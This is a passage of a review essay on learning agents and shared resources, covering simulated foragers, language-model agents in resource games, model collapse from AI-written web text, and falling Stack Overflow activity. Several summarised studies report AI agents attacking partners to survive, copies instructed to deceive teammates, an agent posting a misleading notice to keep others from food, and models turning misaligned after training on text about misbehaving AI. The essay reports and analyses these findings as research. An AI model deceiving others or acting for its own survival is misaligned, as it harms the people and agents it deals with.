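In the "full" rows of the table, which form a prisoner's dilemma, depleting always gives a higher payoff than conserving, so conservers disappear under the replicator equation. Foresight can reverse this outcome. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of Q-learners that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they learn slowly and give enough weight to the future. They tend to repeat an action that went well and switch after one that went badly, which makes cooperation worthwhile over several rounds.

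The proofs do not cover agents that use large neural networks or communicate with each other, so researchers have to study them by experiment. In the equations, the probability of each action in each situation changes separately, but changing a network's weights can alter its behaviour in many situations at once. An agent that reads a message from another agent can also change its behaviour immediately, before it has received any reward for the new behaviour.

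A more basic limit is that the correspondence between evolution and learning applies to the mix of behaviours, not to the number of agents. An organism with poor payoffs leaves fewer descendants, while a learner with poor payoffs changes its behaviour and remains in the population. The correspondence therefore does not show that learners can raise their own carrying capacity.

### Q-learners that change their environment

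Several studies from 2026 simulate the whole loop. Wang and colleagues placed 1,000 simple Q-learners on networks, usually with about four neighbours each, and let their average behaviour change a shared resource. With the payoffs in the table, the learners settled at similar long-run levels on four kinds of network, although the replicator equation alone would have produced endless cycles. Making each conserver more effective improved the resource but reduced the share of agents that conserved, since fewer were needed.

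Speed also mattered, but differently than in the work of Tilman and colleagues. In runs that began with few conservers, a resource that responded 100 times faster than usual fell to zero in the first round and stayed there, even though the learners later switched to conserving. This is partly an artefact, because the change in a single round was larger than the remaining stock, whereas in the continuous equation n can approach zero but never reach it. Still, some real stocks can vanish before their users learn, and a fast response helps only if the resource can recover.

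Wang and colleagues also reversed the payoffs so that a full resource favoured conserving and an exhausted one favoured depleting. When they again started with few conservers, the resource collapsed at the three fastest speeds they tested. At the slowest speed, conserving had time to spread first, and the resource filled up.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, simulated 240 investors and 120 trustees, with each trustee free to repay an investment or keep it. After 3,000 rounds with fixed returns, Guo and colleagues copied the trained population and, in some of the copies, switched on feedback through which successful investments improved later returns. Where potential returns were high, trust was already declining as the agents learned, and the feedback deepened the decline.

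In another condition, trust rose by about one percentage point although the payoffs had not changed. The agents saw only a label for the state of the environment. When the label changed, they had no learned values for the new one, so they initially chose at random, which probably explains some of the increase. This effect would not occur in organisms with fixed traits, because their behaviour does not depend on learning.

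Learning can also leave a population worse off than random behaviour. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, put two types of agent on a ring of 64 patches, 448 that produced a resource and 192 that only consumed it. The agents could not change type, but they could learn where to move. When only the producers learned, they moved toward richer patches and crowded together, and the population's total payoff was 20 per cent lower than under random movement. When both types learned at the same rate, it was 10 per cent lower. Each agent followed its own reward, but moving did not increase total production, and when only the producers learned, the total payoff lost to crowding more than doubled.

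Zhang and Zhao then penalized each agent, during training, for the crowding it imposed on others. This recovered much of the loss, even when measured by the original payoffs. In the evolutionary models, the payoff that drives selection is part of the environment, but the designer of a learning system can choose the reward and so penalize agents for harming their neighbours.

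## Neural-network and language-model agents in simulated resource worlds

Experiments with a fixed number of learned agents can show whether the agents ruin a shared resource or look after it, but not how many agents the resource would support. Showing that requires a population that grows when its members eat well and shrinks when they starve. Only a few experiments with learned agents include such a population, and they provide the most direct evidence on whether learned agents can change their own carrying capacity.

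### Foragers in a world that never resets

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds usually return the world to its starting state after each round. The reset restores any food the agents stripped, so the damage never affects their successors. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, removed the reset, so each generation inherits the food supply as earlier generations left it. Their world is a grid of 200 by 400 cells that runs for a million steps.

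Food regrows faster near other food. In the most fertile part of the grid, an empty cell beside food has a chance of about 0.002 per step of growing some, about forty times the 0.00005 chance for a cell with no food beside it. The agents cannot plant or tend anything, so they can help the supply only by leaving food uneaten.

A small neural network controls each agent. It takes the 15 by 15 cells around the agent as input and outputs a move. The agents have no reward to maximise. Each agent loses 0.025 units of energy per step and gains 1 unit from an item of food, so it must eat once every 40 steps to break even. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps produces a mutated copy of itself in the same cell. An agent dies if its energy stays too low for 200 steps or if it passes the age of 650. The program allows at most 1,000 agents.

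These figures imply a minimum carrying capacity. Even if the agents ate every patch down to bare ground, the 80,000 cells would produce about 80,000 × 0.00005 = 4 items of food per step, enough for 4/0.025 = 160 agents. A population that left patches standing could be several times larger.

In three of the five runs, the population collapsed after several generations, although Hamon and colleagues had tuned the settings for stability. They analysed one of the two surviving runs in detail. Food was plentiful at first, so the population grew, and the agents ate most of the grid bare. The population and the food supply then rose and fell in turn, as predator and prey populations do. The agents' average lifespan increased while food was becoming scarcer, so evolution was producing better foragers. From about step 200,000, some agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever food they met,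 while others stayed beside a patch of food and ate sparingly as it spread.

In the other surviving run, the agents destroyed every large patch and lived on the isolated items that appear at random. Almost all of the agents were travellers. The population had presumably reduced its carrying capacity close to its minimum.

To test for restraint, Hamon and colleagues put each of 50 agents from the end of the first run alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine ate less readily when food was abundant than when it was scarce, which makes sense where uneaten food multiplies. When the researchers let the agents reproduce during the test, average consumption rose significantly. But the groups slowed down again after the first rush, and their members spread out and waited beside food.

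Offspring appear in their parent's cell, so a patch an agent spares may feed its own descendants rather than its neighbours. Hamon and colleagues suggest this could explain the restraint, but did not test this explanation.

### Stranded resources and larger worlds

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own evolved neural network, on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The agents need water, energy and biomass. Every body contains a fixed amount of biomass, and a parent must collect enough extra to build its child. When an agent dies, its biomass stays where it fell, and energy slowly grows on loose biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, but agents can leave it where no living agent can reach it.

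On a grid of 256 by 256 cells with a sea and a beach, agents with no sense of direction multiplied in the water. Now and then one wandered onto land, failed to find its way back and died there, which moved a little biomass out of the sea. By step 50,000 the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled. By step 125,000 almost all of it was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000. This was a slow form of ecological suicide, even though all the biomass the population had started with still existed.

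When Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents a compass, the population began to decline in the same way. But around step 150,000, some agents evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water, a behavior the researchers call mining. These agents cleared the beach within 50,000 steps, and the population remained largely stable until the run ended at two million steps.

Mining was more reliable, and extinction rarer, in larger worlds. The table gives the number of runs out of four.

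| Grid size | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In a further 192 runs, populations on the 128 grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512 grid. To test whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones, Bejjani and colleagues ran 4 large, 16 medium and 64 small worlds, each set with the same total area and total number of starting agents. Mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. They conclude that a world's size changes its ecology.

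The test rules out the possibility that a large world behaves like separate small ones, but connected regions could produce the same result. A 512 grid has the area of sixteen 128 grids. If mining had an even chance of arising in each region, it would almost certainly arise in at least one of the sixteen, and descendants of the agents there could resettle the rest. The linked flasks of microbes benefited from variety and migration in a similar way.

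The same study measured carrying capacity fairly directly. Beach worlds with compasses approached a similar population size within 50,000 steps whether they started with 128 agents or 8,192. Putting biomass in eight times as many cells at the start raised the average peak population only about 3.3 times, from 1,608 to 5,353, so biomass was probably not the only limit.

Agents could also make fuller use of a fixed supply. In an all-water world of the largest size, researchers gave some populations eyesight, which the agents had to evolve a use for. These populations averaged about 63,200 agents, while blind ones averaged about 22,800. Living agents contained 37 per cent of all biomass with eyesight and 15 per cent without it.

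### Language-model agents that reproduce

In Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation, agents that follow simple rules gather sugar from a grid. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language models in a similar world. Agents use 1 unit of energy per step if they stay still and 2 if they move. Producing a child uses 150, and an agent with no energy dies. The agents' instructions include these rules but no directive to survive or reproduce.

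With plentiful food, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test only on this cheap model because each agent costs money to run. In later runs, where agents could also share energy or attack one another, the researchers stopped births once there were 60 agents. Neither experiment measured how many agents the food could support.

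They also put pairs of agents with little energy in a world with no food. GPT-4o attacked its partner in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The reported averages fit a sample of only six trials per model. One word of framing also changed GPT-4o's attack rate so much that it is hard to read the attacks as a settled drive to survive.

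*TerraLingua* (2026) added a maximum lifespan of 100 steps and texts that agents can leave on the ground for others to read, edit or destroy. Each run starts with twenty agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

| Condition | Average duration of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Scarce food, one step of history | 1,671 |
| Scarce food, twenty steps of history | 755 |
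| Abundant food, twenty steps of history | 419 |
| Scarce food, instructions to be creative | 108 |
| Scarce food, texts that nobody can read | 2,251 |

Populations with abundant food died out sooner than those with scarce food and the same history. The runs varied widely, so the difference may be partly chance, but a lack of food clearly did not end the populations that had plenty of it. The agents in the creative condition wrote a great deal and rarely foraged or reproduced. Since no agent can live beyond 100 steps, an average duration of 108 steps means there was hardly a second generation. These populations died out because of how their agents behaved, even though the food could have supported more of them.

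The texts became part of the agents' environment, but they could not make more food grow. One agent left a notice that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it aimed to keep others away. Populations lasted longest when no agent could read the texts, which *TerraLingua* attributes to each agent having less information to handle.

### Groups that share a fixed supply

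Most work on language models and common-pool resources keeps the group the same size. The usual test is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), it has five agents, each running its own copy of the same model. They share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that factories pollute, and the arithmetic is the same for all three. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, each agent privately names an amount to take from the stock, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a limit of 100 units. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

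If the five agents take 10 units each, 50 remain and the stock returns to 100. If they take 12 each, the stock is 80 after one round and 40 after two, and it runs out in the third. The agents can preserve or destroy the stock, but they cannot raise the limit.

Only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. A group can also fail because the supply is too small to meet everyone's needs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) distinguishes between these causes by calculating what a single planner could have achieved with the same supply.

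One successor, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), lets the group shrink. Five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent, move resources or remove a member. In the hardest setting, the population starts above carrying capacity, so the harvest cannot feed all five agents. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but they almost never passed them.

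Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that whether more capable agents do better with a shared resource depends on how scarce it is. In every round, seven agents each decide whether to try to use a resource with room for C of them, such as a set of charging points. If C or fewer try, those that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded, and those that tried lose a point while the others gain one.

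Each agent runs a language model of 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The model receives the numbers that tried in recent rounds and predicts the next one. A setting called disposition then determines how far the agent acts on the forecast or against it. Johnson compared five versions of the population:

1. identical agents that try at random
2. identical models whose dispositions change with experience
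3. different models with fixed dispositions
4. different models whose dispositions change with experience
5. the same as version 4, with agents that also form groups with others of similar disposition.

The most elaborate populations overloaded the resource more often than the random one when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when there was room for more. The crossover was also at about half in populations of 11 and 15. Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the blocs that act together, which usually contained three, three and one agents. A bloc of three overloads two charging points by itself but fits easily into four. Even with room for only two agents, grouping reduced overloads by 12 percentage points compared with version 4.

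The title claims more than the main experiment supports. The populations differ in variety, learning and grouping, but the language models are all small and their weights never change. The random agents also have an advantage, because the program makes each one try with probability C/7, so their average demand equals the capacity C. When the resource has room for only one agent, they would overload it in about 26 per cent of rounds, against 92 per cent for version 5.

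Johnson adds that some agents did very well while the system failed. With room for one, those that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds. But most of those wins came from staying away from the resource, because that is the only way to win an overloaded round. Johnson also reports more direct evidence on capability from Mori and colleagues, who ran the game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that more capable models did worse. Stronger models have since replaced all three. C stays the same whatever the agents do, so the game tests crowding and has no environmental feedback.

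### Agents that can invest in the supply

In the game Clean Up, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, but agents are rewarded only for eating apples, not for cleaning. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, on a harder version of the game. Each model played as a team of five copies. The agents could not talk to one another and had to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. They had five attempts on the same map and could keep notes between attempts.

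The agents did clean, and almost every model earned more on its second attempt than on its first. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, kept its gain. For several others, the gain faded and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning.

A second world is an orchard where a picked apple regrows only while other apples remain nearby. Every team eventually ate all the apples, even though the strongest model's notes explicitly described the dilemma. Guo and colleagues then formed a team from five different models. One cooperative agent kept the river usable and earned less by doing so, but it could not save the orchard because the others could pick any apple it left. The result comes from three sampled configurations of each world.

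Other agents can exploit an agent's willingness to clean. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four copies of the small model Gemma 3 choose between harvesting and cleaning in each round, and instructed some copies to deceive the others. A lone deceiver among three agents with neutral instructions earned 3.9 points per round to their 2.0 when the agents could not send messages, and 7.9 to their 1.2 when they could.

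The total earnings of the group with a deceiver nevertheless rose from 10.0 to 11.5 when messages were allowed. Groups without a deceiver earned less, between 8.4 and 8.7 with messages, because they cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. If agents multiplied in proportion to their earnings, deceivers would spread as cheats do within a flask of microbes. The game always has four players, so it doesn't test how that spread would affect the supply.

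A simulated farm comes closest to a population of learning agents that raises its own carrying capacity. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) simulates a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a nourishing crop, a weed that crowds it out and a less rewarding wild plant. The agents can carry water, move seeds and remove weeds. They learn by reinforcement from their own rewards, and the program contains no instruction to farm.

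Groups of four agents learned to weed in summer and to spread water and seeds in winter, and the crop became far more abundant than it was without them. They learned to do this only if wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to later rewards. A year lasts 40 steps, so a reward one year away keeps 96 per cent of its value with a discount factor of 0.999, as in the successful runs, but would keep less than 2 per cent with a factor of 0.9. Agents that had learned to farm kept farming when wild food became plentiful again.

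In groups of more than about five agents, too many ate what others had grown, and farming did not become established. The threshold rose to about ten when agents kept their positions from one round to the next, perhaps because farmers then stayed closer to the places they had farmed.

The researchers next let the population change. An agent produced a copy with the same network when its total reward rose above an upper threshold, and died when that total fell below a lower one. Free riders could reproduce under the same rules. Where farming emerged, the population grew to the program's maximum of 32, and the crop grew faster than linearly, even after the population had stopped growing. Where farming did not emerge, the population stayed at 15.

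Hamon and colleagues describe this copying as social learning that acts as a "firewall" against cheaters. A plainer word for it is inheritance, because a newcomer starts with the network of an agent that has already done well, usually a farmer, instead of learning from scratch where it can live off other agents' crops.

Population and supply rise together here, but the experiment does not measure carrying capacity. The population reached the program's maximum before reaching any limit the crop might have set, and free riders might return in a larger population. The flat population of 15 is also an unreliable baseline, because agents that stay between the two thresholds neither multiply nor die, regardless of supply. The program also resets the plants every 1,024 steps, so descendants inherit the skill of farming without inheriting the fields.

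The 2023 foragers, by contrast, lived in a landscape that lasted but that they could not cultivate. None of these experiments has yet combined a freely growing population with both the means to increase its supply and a world where the increase lasts. The language-model experiments are further from this combination, because the agents that reproduce cannot increase their food, and the experiments where agents can clean a river do not include reproduction.

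## Training data: when model output feeds later models

Unlike most simulated agents, deployed language models have a lasting environment that they change. They write text, people publish some of it on the web, and developers collect web pages to train later models. Many of these pages come from Common Crawl, a foundation that has regularly scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive. Developers filter out some of the archived pages before training.

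### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate of the share of web pages containing text that AI generated or edited. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans made between January 2019 and August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022 and about 24 per cent in the latest scan, with a likely range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

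Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so Visokay and colleagues corrected for both errors. They ran their main detector on pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was AI-generated, and treated every page it flagged as a false alarm. They measured how much AI text it missed using collections of text of known origin. The detector caught 72 per cent of the AI-generated text in one large English collection but only 36 per cent in other languages, so the non-English estimates are less certain.

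AI text is unevenly spread. It appeared on 33 per cent of pages written only in English and 17 per cent of pages with no English. The share was 30 per cent on .com sites and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov sites. Sites with few inbound links, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, accounted for about four fifths of the increase. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites will therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests. Companies seldom publish how much of their training data is AI text.

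Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and main detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* but found signs of AI writing on only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors. Correcting for missed text at the rate above would raise their figure only to about 14 per cent, so something else must explain most of the gap. One likely reason is that they used a stricter threshold, since they flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from before ChatGPT, whereas Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more text that people wrote and AI edited.

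Both estimates cover old pages as well as new ones. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at newly published English-language sites and classified about 35 per cent of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues also found AI writing on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date, which make up 10 to 15 per cent of the total, according to Pew Research Center.

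The new text is also less varied in meaning. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resembled one another 33 per cent more than other sites did on a standard measure of semantic similarity. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy or in the variety of writing styles, although a 33-month sample could miss a small change.

### How repeated training loses variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In the simplest example, the model is a bell curve with a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. We draw 100 samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat the process with each new curve.

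The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. It sets the new mean to the samples' average and the new variance to their average squared distance from that average. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so with n samples the expected variance is

(n − 1)/n × the old variance

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its original value. Most runs end below this average, because a few runs with a large variance raise it. The median run keeps about 13 per cent of its original variance.

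Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the 1 per cent bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 100 generations. This happens because random errors multiply. A curve that is narrow by chance produces only narrow samples for the next generation. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that this kind of refitting ends in collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stays in use. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the spread vanishes after roughly n generations, where n is the number of samples per generation, so larger samples delay the loss.

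Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a word occurs once in a body of text, and a model learns the frequency of every word exactly. If the model generates a new text of the same length, that text will still omit the word about 37 per cent of the time, and a later model trained only on a text without the word cannot learn it. For a word that occurs ten times, the chance of omission is about 1 in 22,000. Small populations lose rare genes in an equivalent way, through genetic drift.

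Real models also have limited capacity, and common methods of generating text favour likely wordings. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that these methods would make even a perfect model over-represent common text. Larger samples do not correct this bias. If each generation's output has 10 per cent less variance than its training data, only 35 per cent of the original variance remains after ten generations.

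Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues first demonstrated model collapse in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They had a small model continue passages from Wikipedia, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare material, while their average performance looked stable. Later their output narrowed and eventually became nonsensical.

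### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each generation's samples replace the previous ones. If we instead keep all the samples and fit each new curve to the whole collection, the newest 100 samples make up only 1/k of the collection at generation k, and the expected variance shrinks by 1/k² per cent. The losses are 1 per cent, then 0.25, then 0.11, and so on. They shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of its original value.

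Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Each model's predictions became training data for the next. The error kept growing when new data replaced old, but if the data accumulated, it stayed below a fixed limit however many generations followed. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

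This result assumes that the original human data stays in the collection, that every model trains on all of it, and that each generation adds a fixed amount of randomly sampled model output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left it to later work to study the effects of adding fresh human data, having people filter the data, and varying the amount of synthetic data.

Text on the web mostly accumulates rather than being replaced. Archives preserve text from before ChatGPT, and people continue to write. The archives preserve variety much as the cloud of rare species in the Tangled Nature model does through a quake. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some human data as the simple remedy that followed the first warnings about collapse.

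However, accumulation limits random errors better than consistent bias. Suppose again that each model's output has 10 per cent less variance than the collection it learned from. If the collection starts with one batch of human data and each generation adds an equal batch of output, the variance falls to 81 per cent of its original level after ten generations and 66 per cent after a hundred. It continues to fall indefinitely, but more slowly with each generation.

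Fresh human text stops the decline. If 65 per cent of each new batch is human, an estimate based on new websites in 2025, the variance settles at about 95 per cent of its original level. If only 10 per cent is human, it settles at about 53 per cent. These numbers are not forecasts, because a language model is far more complicated than a bell curve, but they suggest that continued human writing matters more than whether AI text is present.

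### Filters and a variety of models

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it generated than to text it has not seen. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues used this difference to reduce the influence of synthetic text without identifying AI-written pages. Their training method skips any word or part of a word to which the model already gives a high probability, such as more than 90 per cent. In tests on small Llama and Gemma models, training could include over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance collapsed.

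Conditions in their test were harsher than on the web. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, including text by people, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100 per cent to about 15 per cent. But the filter may work less well on the web, where much of the AI text comes from other companies' models. The filter can also overcorrect. In a bell-curve version of the test, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, but a threshold of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

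A variety of models can also slow collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part and generated new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output and divided it among the copies for the next round.

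A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had all the human text. Over ten rounds, groups of four did best on average. The group of 16 started badly, with a sixteenth of the data for each model, but improved over time. With larger models of 350 million parameters, the single model deteriorated faster and the best group size rose from four to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best group size.

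The network of linked flasks also did better when its microbial communities differed and exchanged members. But the language models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and in the main runs they always chose highly probable continuations. Hodel and West also describe today's large models as broadly similar in their output. If they are right, the web has less protection than one would expect from the number of AI companies.

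None of this research identifies a released commercial model harmed by collapse. Commercial models have improved while AI text has spread, although better training methods could be hiding some damage. Dolezal and colleagues expect any harm to occur mainly in pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of general text. Later stages mostly use data that developers produce for those stages.

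### Systems that retrieve their own answers

Model output can also affect later answers without retraining. Many chatbots search the web and read the pages they find before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tested what happens when those pages include articles based on the model's own earlier answers.

Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite, ran 1,528 simulations using 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model used a set of web pages to answer a question ten times. A model then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which either replaced some of the pages or were added to them. One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" The ten answers differed at first, but by the fifth round they all named the same streamers. When the researchers repeated the simulation,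 the answers settled on different streamers.

Answers collapsed in 79.6 per cent of simulations. For questions that compare things such as products or people, collapse meant that all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, it meant that every pair of answers the researchers compared had essentially the same meaning. Answers did not collapse when the researchers added no articles by the model.

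In the most realistic version, the original pages stayed available and the model had to find its articles through a search. Answers still collapsed for about three quarters of the questions. Keeping the human data did not prevent this because the model favoured articles based on its own answers. In one analysis, it cited 39 per cent of those articles, compared with 9 per cent of other AI-written pages and 7 per cent of human-written pages. Its own articles still had an advantage of about 26 percentage points after Druck and Smith accounted for quality.

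It is unknown whether this happens on the real web. The simulations added no new human-written pages and assumed that people would publish articles based on the model's answers. Search companies may already remove near-duplicates. A detector classified 43 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as AI-generated, but could not identify which model had written them. If this kind of collapse occurs, it could happen much faster than collapse through training, because a new page can influence an answer as soon as a search finds it.

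### Text about AI

Models trained on web text that describes how AI systems behave may behave in similar ways. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that an intermediate version of a model responded to certain prompts as if it were in a fictional scenario from the company's research on deceptive AI. Anthropic traced this behaviour to transcripts from that research, which an earlier Claude model had produced and which had entered the training data.

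Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about AI systems that misbehave made the models give more misaligned responses, meaning ones that conflict with their developers' intentions. Adding documents about well-behaved systems reduced the rate of misaligned responses from 45 to 9 per cent. Further training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

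The researchers deliberately increased the amount of this text, so ordinary discussion on the web may have a smaller effect. But the loop could work in either direction, even without a loss of variety. Reports of misbehaviour could encourage more of it, leading to more reports, and accounts of good behaviour could have the opposite effect.

### Data that developers generate and check

Developers also generate training data on purpose. The usual method is to have a model attempt many problems, check the answers, and train on the correct ones. If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, 32 attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 97 per cent of the time. Training on such solutions can make the next model more reliable.

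DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1. According to its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sampled several answers to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and collected about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It combined these with about 200,000 examples of other kinds and used them to train smaller models, which became much better at mathematics. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic text in a single stage.

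This is consistent with the work on model collapse, because checking adds information. Unchecked output contains nothing about the world beyond what the model got from its training data and context. Testing a program or checking a proof shows which of the model's attempts work. The method is harder to use where no reliable check exists, as in much of history or politics. It also yields no examples from problems the model never solves and many from easy ones, so developers have to balance the examples or the training data will lose variety in another way.

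Producing checked data is the nearest counterpart in training data to enlarging a food supply, because it adds useful material that did not exist before. Developers also have a reason to do it. A company can keep its checked data private and use it to improve its own models, so it gets most of the benefit of the checking it paid for. Similarly, a daisy on Daisyworld that improves the temperature benefits more than its neighbours do. Cleaning up the public web is more like improving the temperature in a well-mixed flask, where every competitor benefits equally.

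However, better data does not directly increase the number of models that can run. Once a company has trained a model, it can run more copies without further training text, up to the limit set by its computing power. More data can make the copies more useful, which may increase demand for them.

### Whether this is niche construction

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, describes the spread of model output into later training data as niche construction. If we count the output that people publish, language models significantly modify their environment, which is the first of Laland and colleagues' two conditions.

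It is less certain that they meet the second condition, a change in selection pressures. Web text changes what a model learns, but companies decide which models to keep and develop. Dalla Riva distinguishes between the text that teaches a model to predict the next word and the benchmarks, uses and customer preferences by which people judge it. AI text on the web mainly affects the first, which is more like changing the food young animals grow up on than changing which of them survive.

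AI text could also affect selection. If it makes the web a worse source of training data, companies with better filters or private data will gain an advantage, and their models and methods may spread. This is plausible, but to show it, researchers would have to find that AI text on the web changed which kinds of model did best, not just that it lowered the average quality of models.

Dalla Riva also asks whether whole families of models meet the usual conditions for natural selection, and considers this more plausible for small experimental populations than for commercial models. Engineers' deliberate changes and borrowing from competitors may only speed up the process. Rapid shifts in what developers and customers want are a more serious problem, because they change which features selection favours.

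The term "niche construction" reasonably describes the loop, but it does not predict whether the data will get better or worse. Dalla Riva's equations treat the training environment as fixed at any given time and omit the effect of the models' own text on it.

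## Stack Overflow and other public sources of knowledge that AI draws on

AI use can add machine-written text to the web and reduce how much people write there. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't need to ask in public, so nobody else can read the reply. This matters to AI companies because their models learned from public questions and answers. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programming site Stack Overflow and its sister sites supply about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text.

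Programmers have asked and answered one another's questions on Stack Overflow since 2008. Reading an answer does not use it up, so the archive is not a common-pool resource in the way a pasture is. AI can still degrade the archive if it leads people to post new answers more slowly while the old ones go out of date.

### The fall in questions and answers

Posting on Stack Overflow was already declining when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users posted about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and about 60,000 a week in 2022. Six months after the release, they were posting about 40,000 a week.

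*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, to separate ChatGPT's effect from the decline that began before its release. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics.

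The comparison removes changes that all the sites share. For example, if Stack Overflow loses a third of its posts while the others lose 11 per cent, its relative loss is 25 per cent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a relative loss of 15 per cent on average over the six months and about 25 per cent by the end. These are probably underestimates, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions. Questions alone fell by about 10 per cent on average, so answers seem to have fallen further, though the estimate for questions is less certain.

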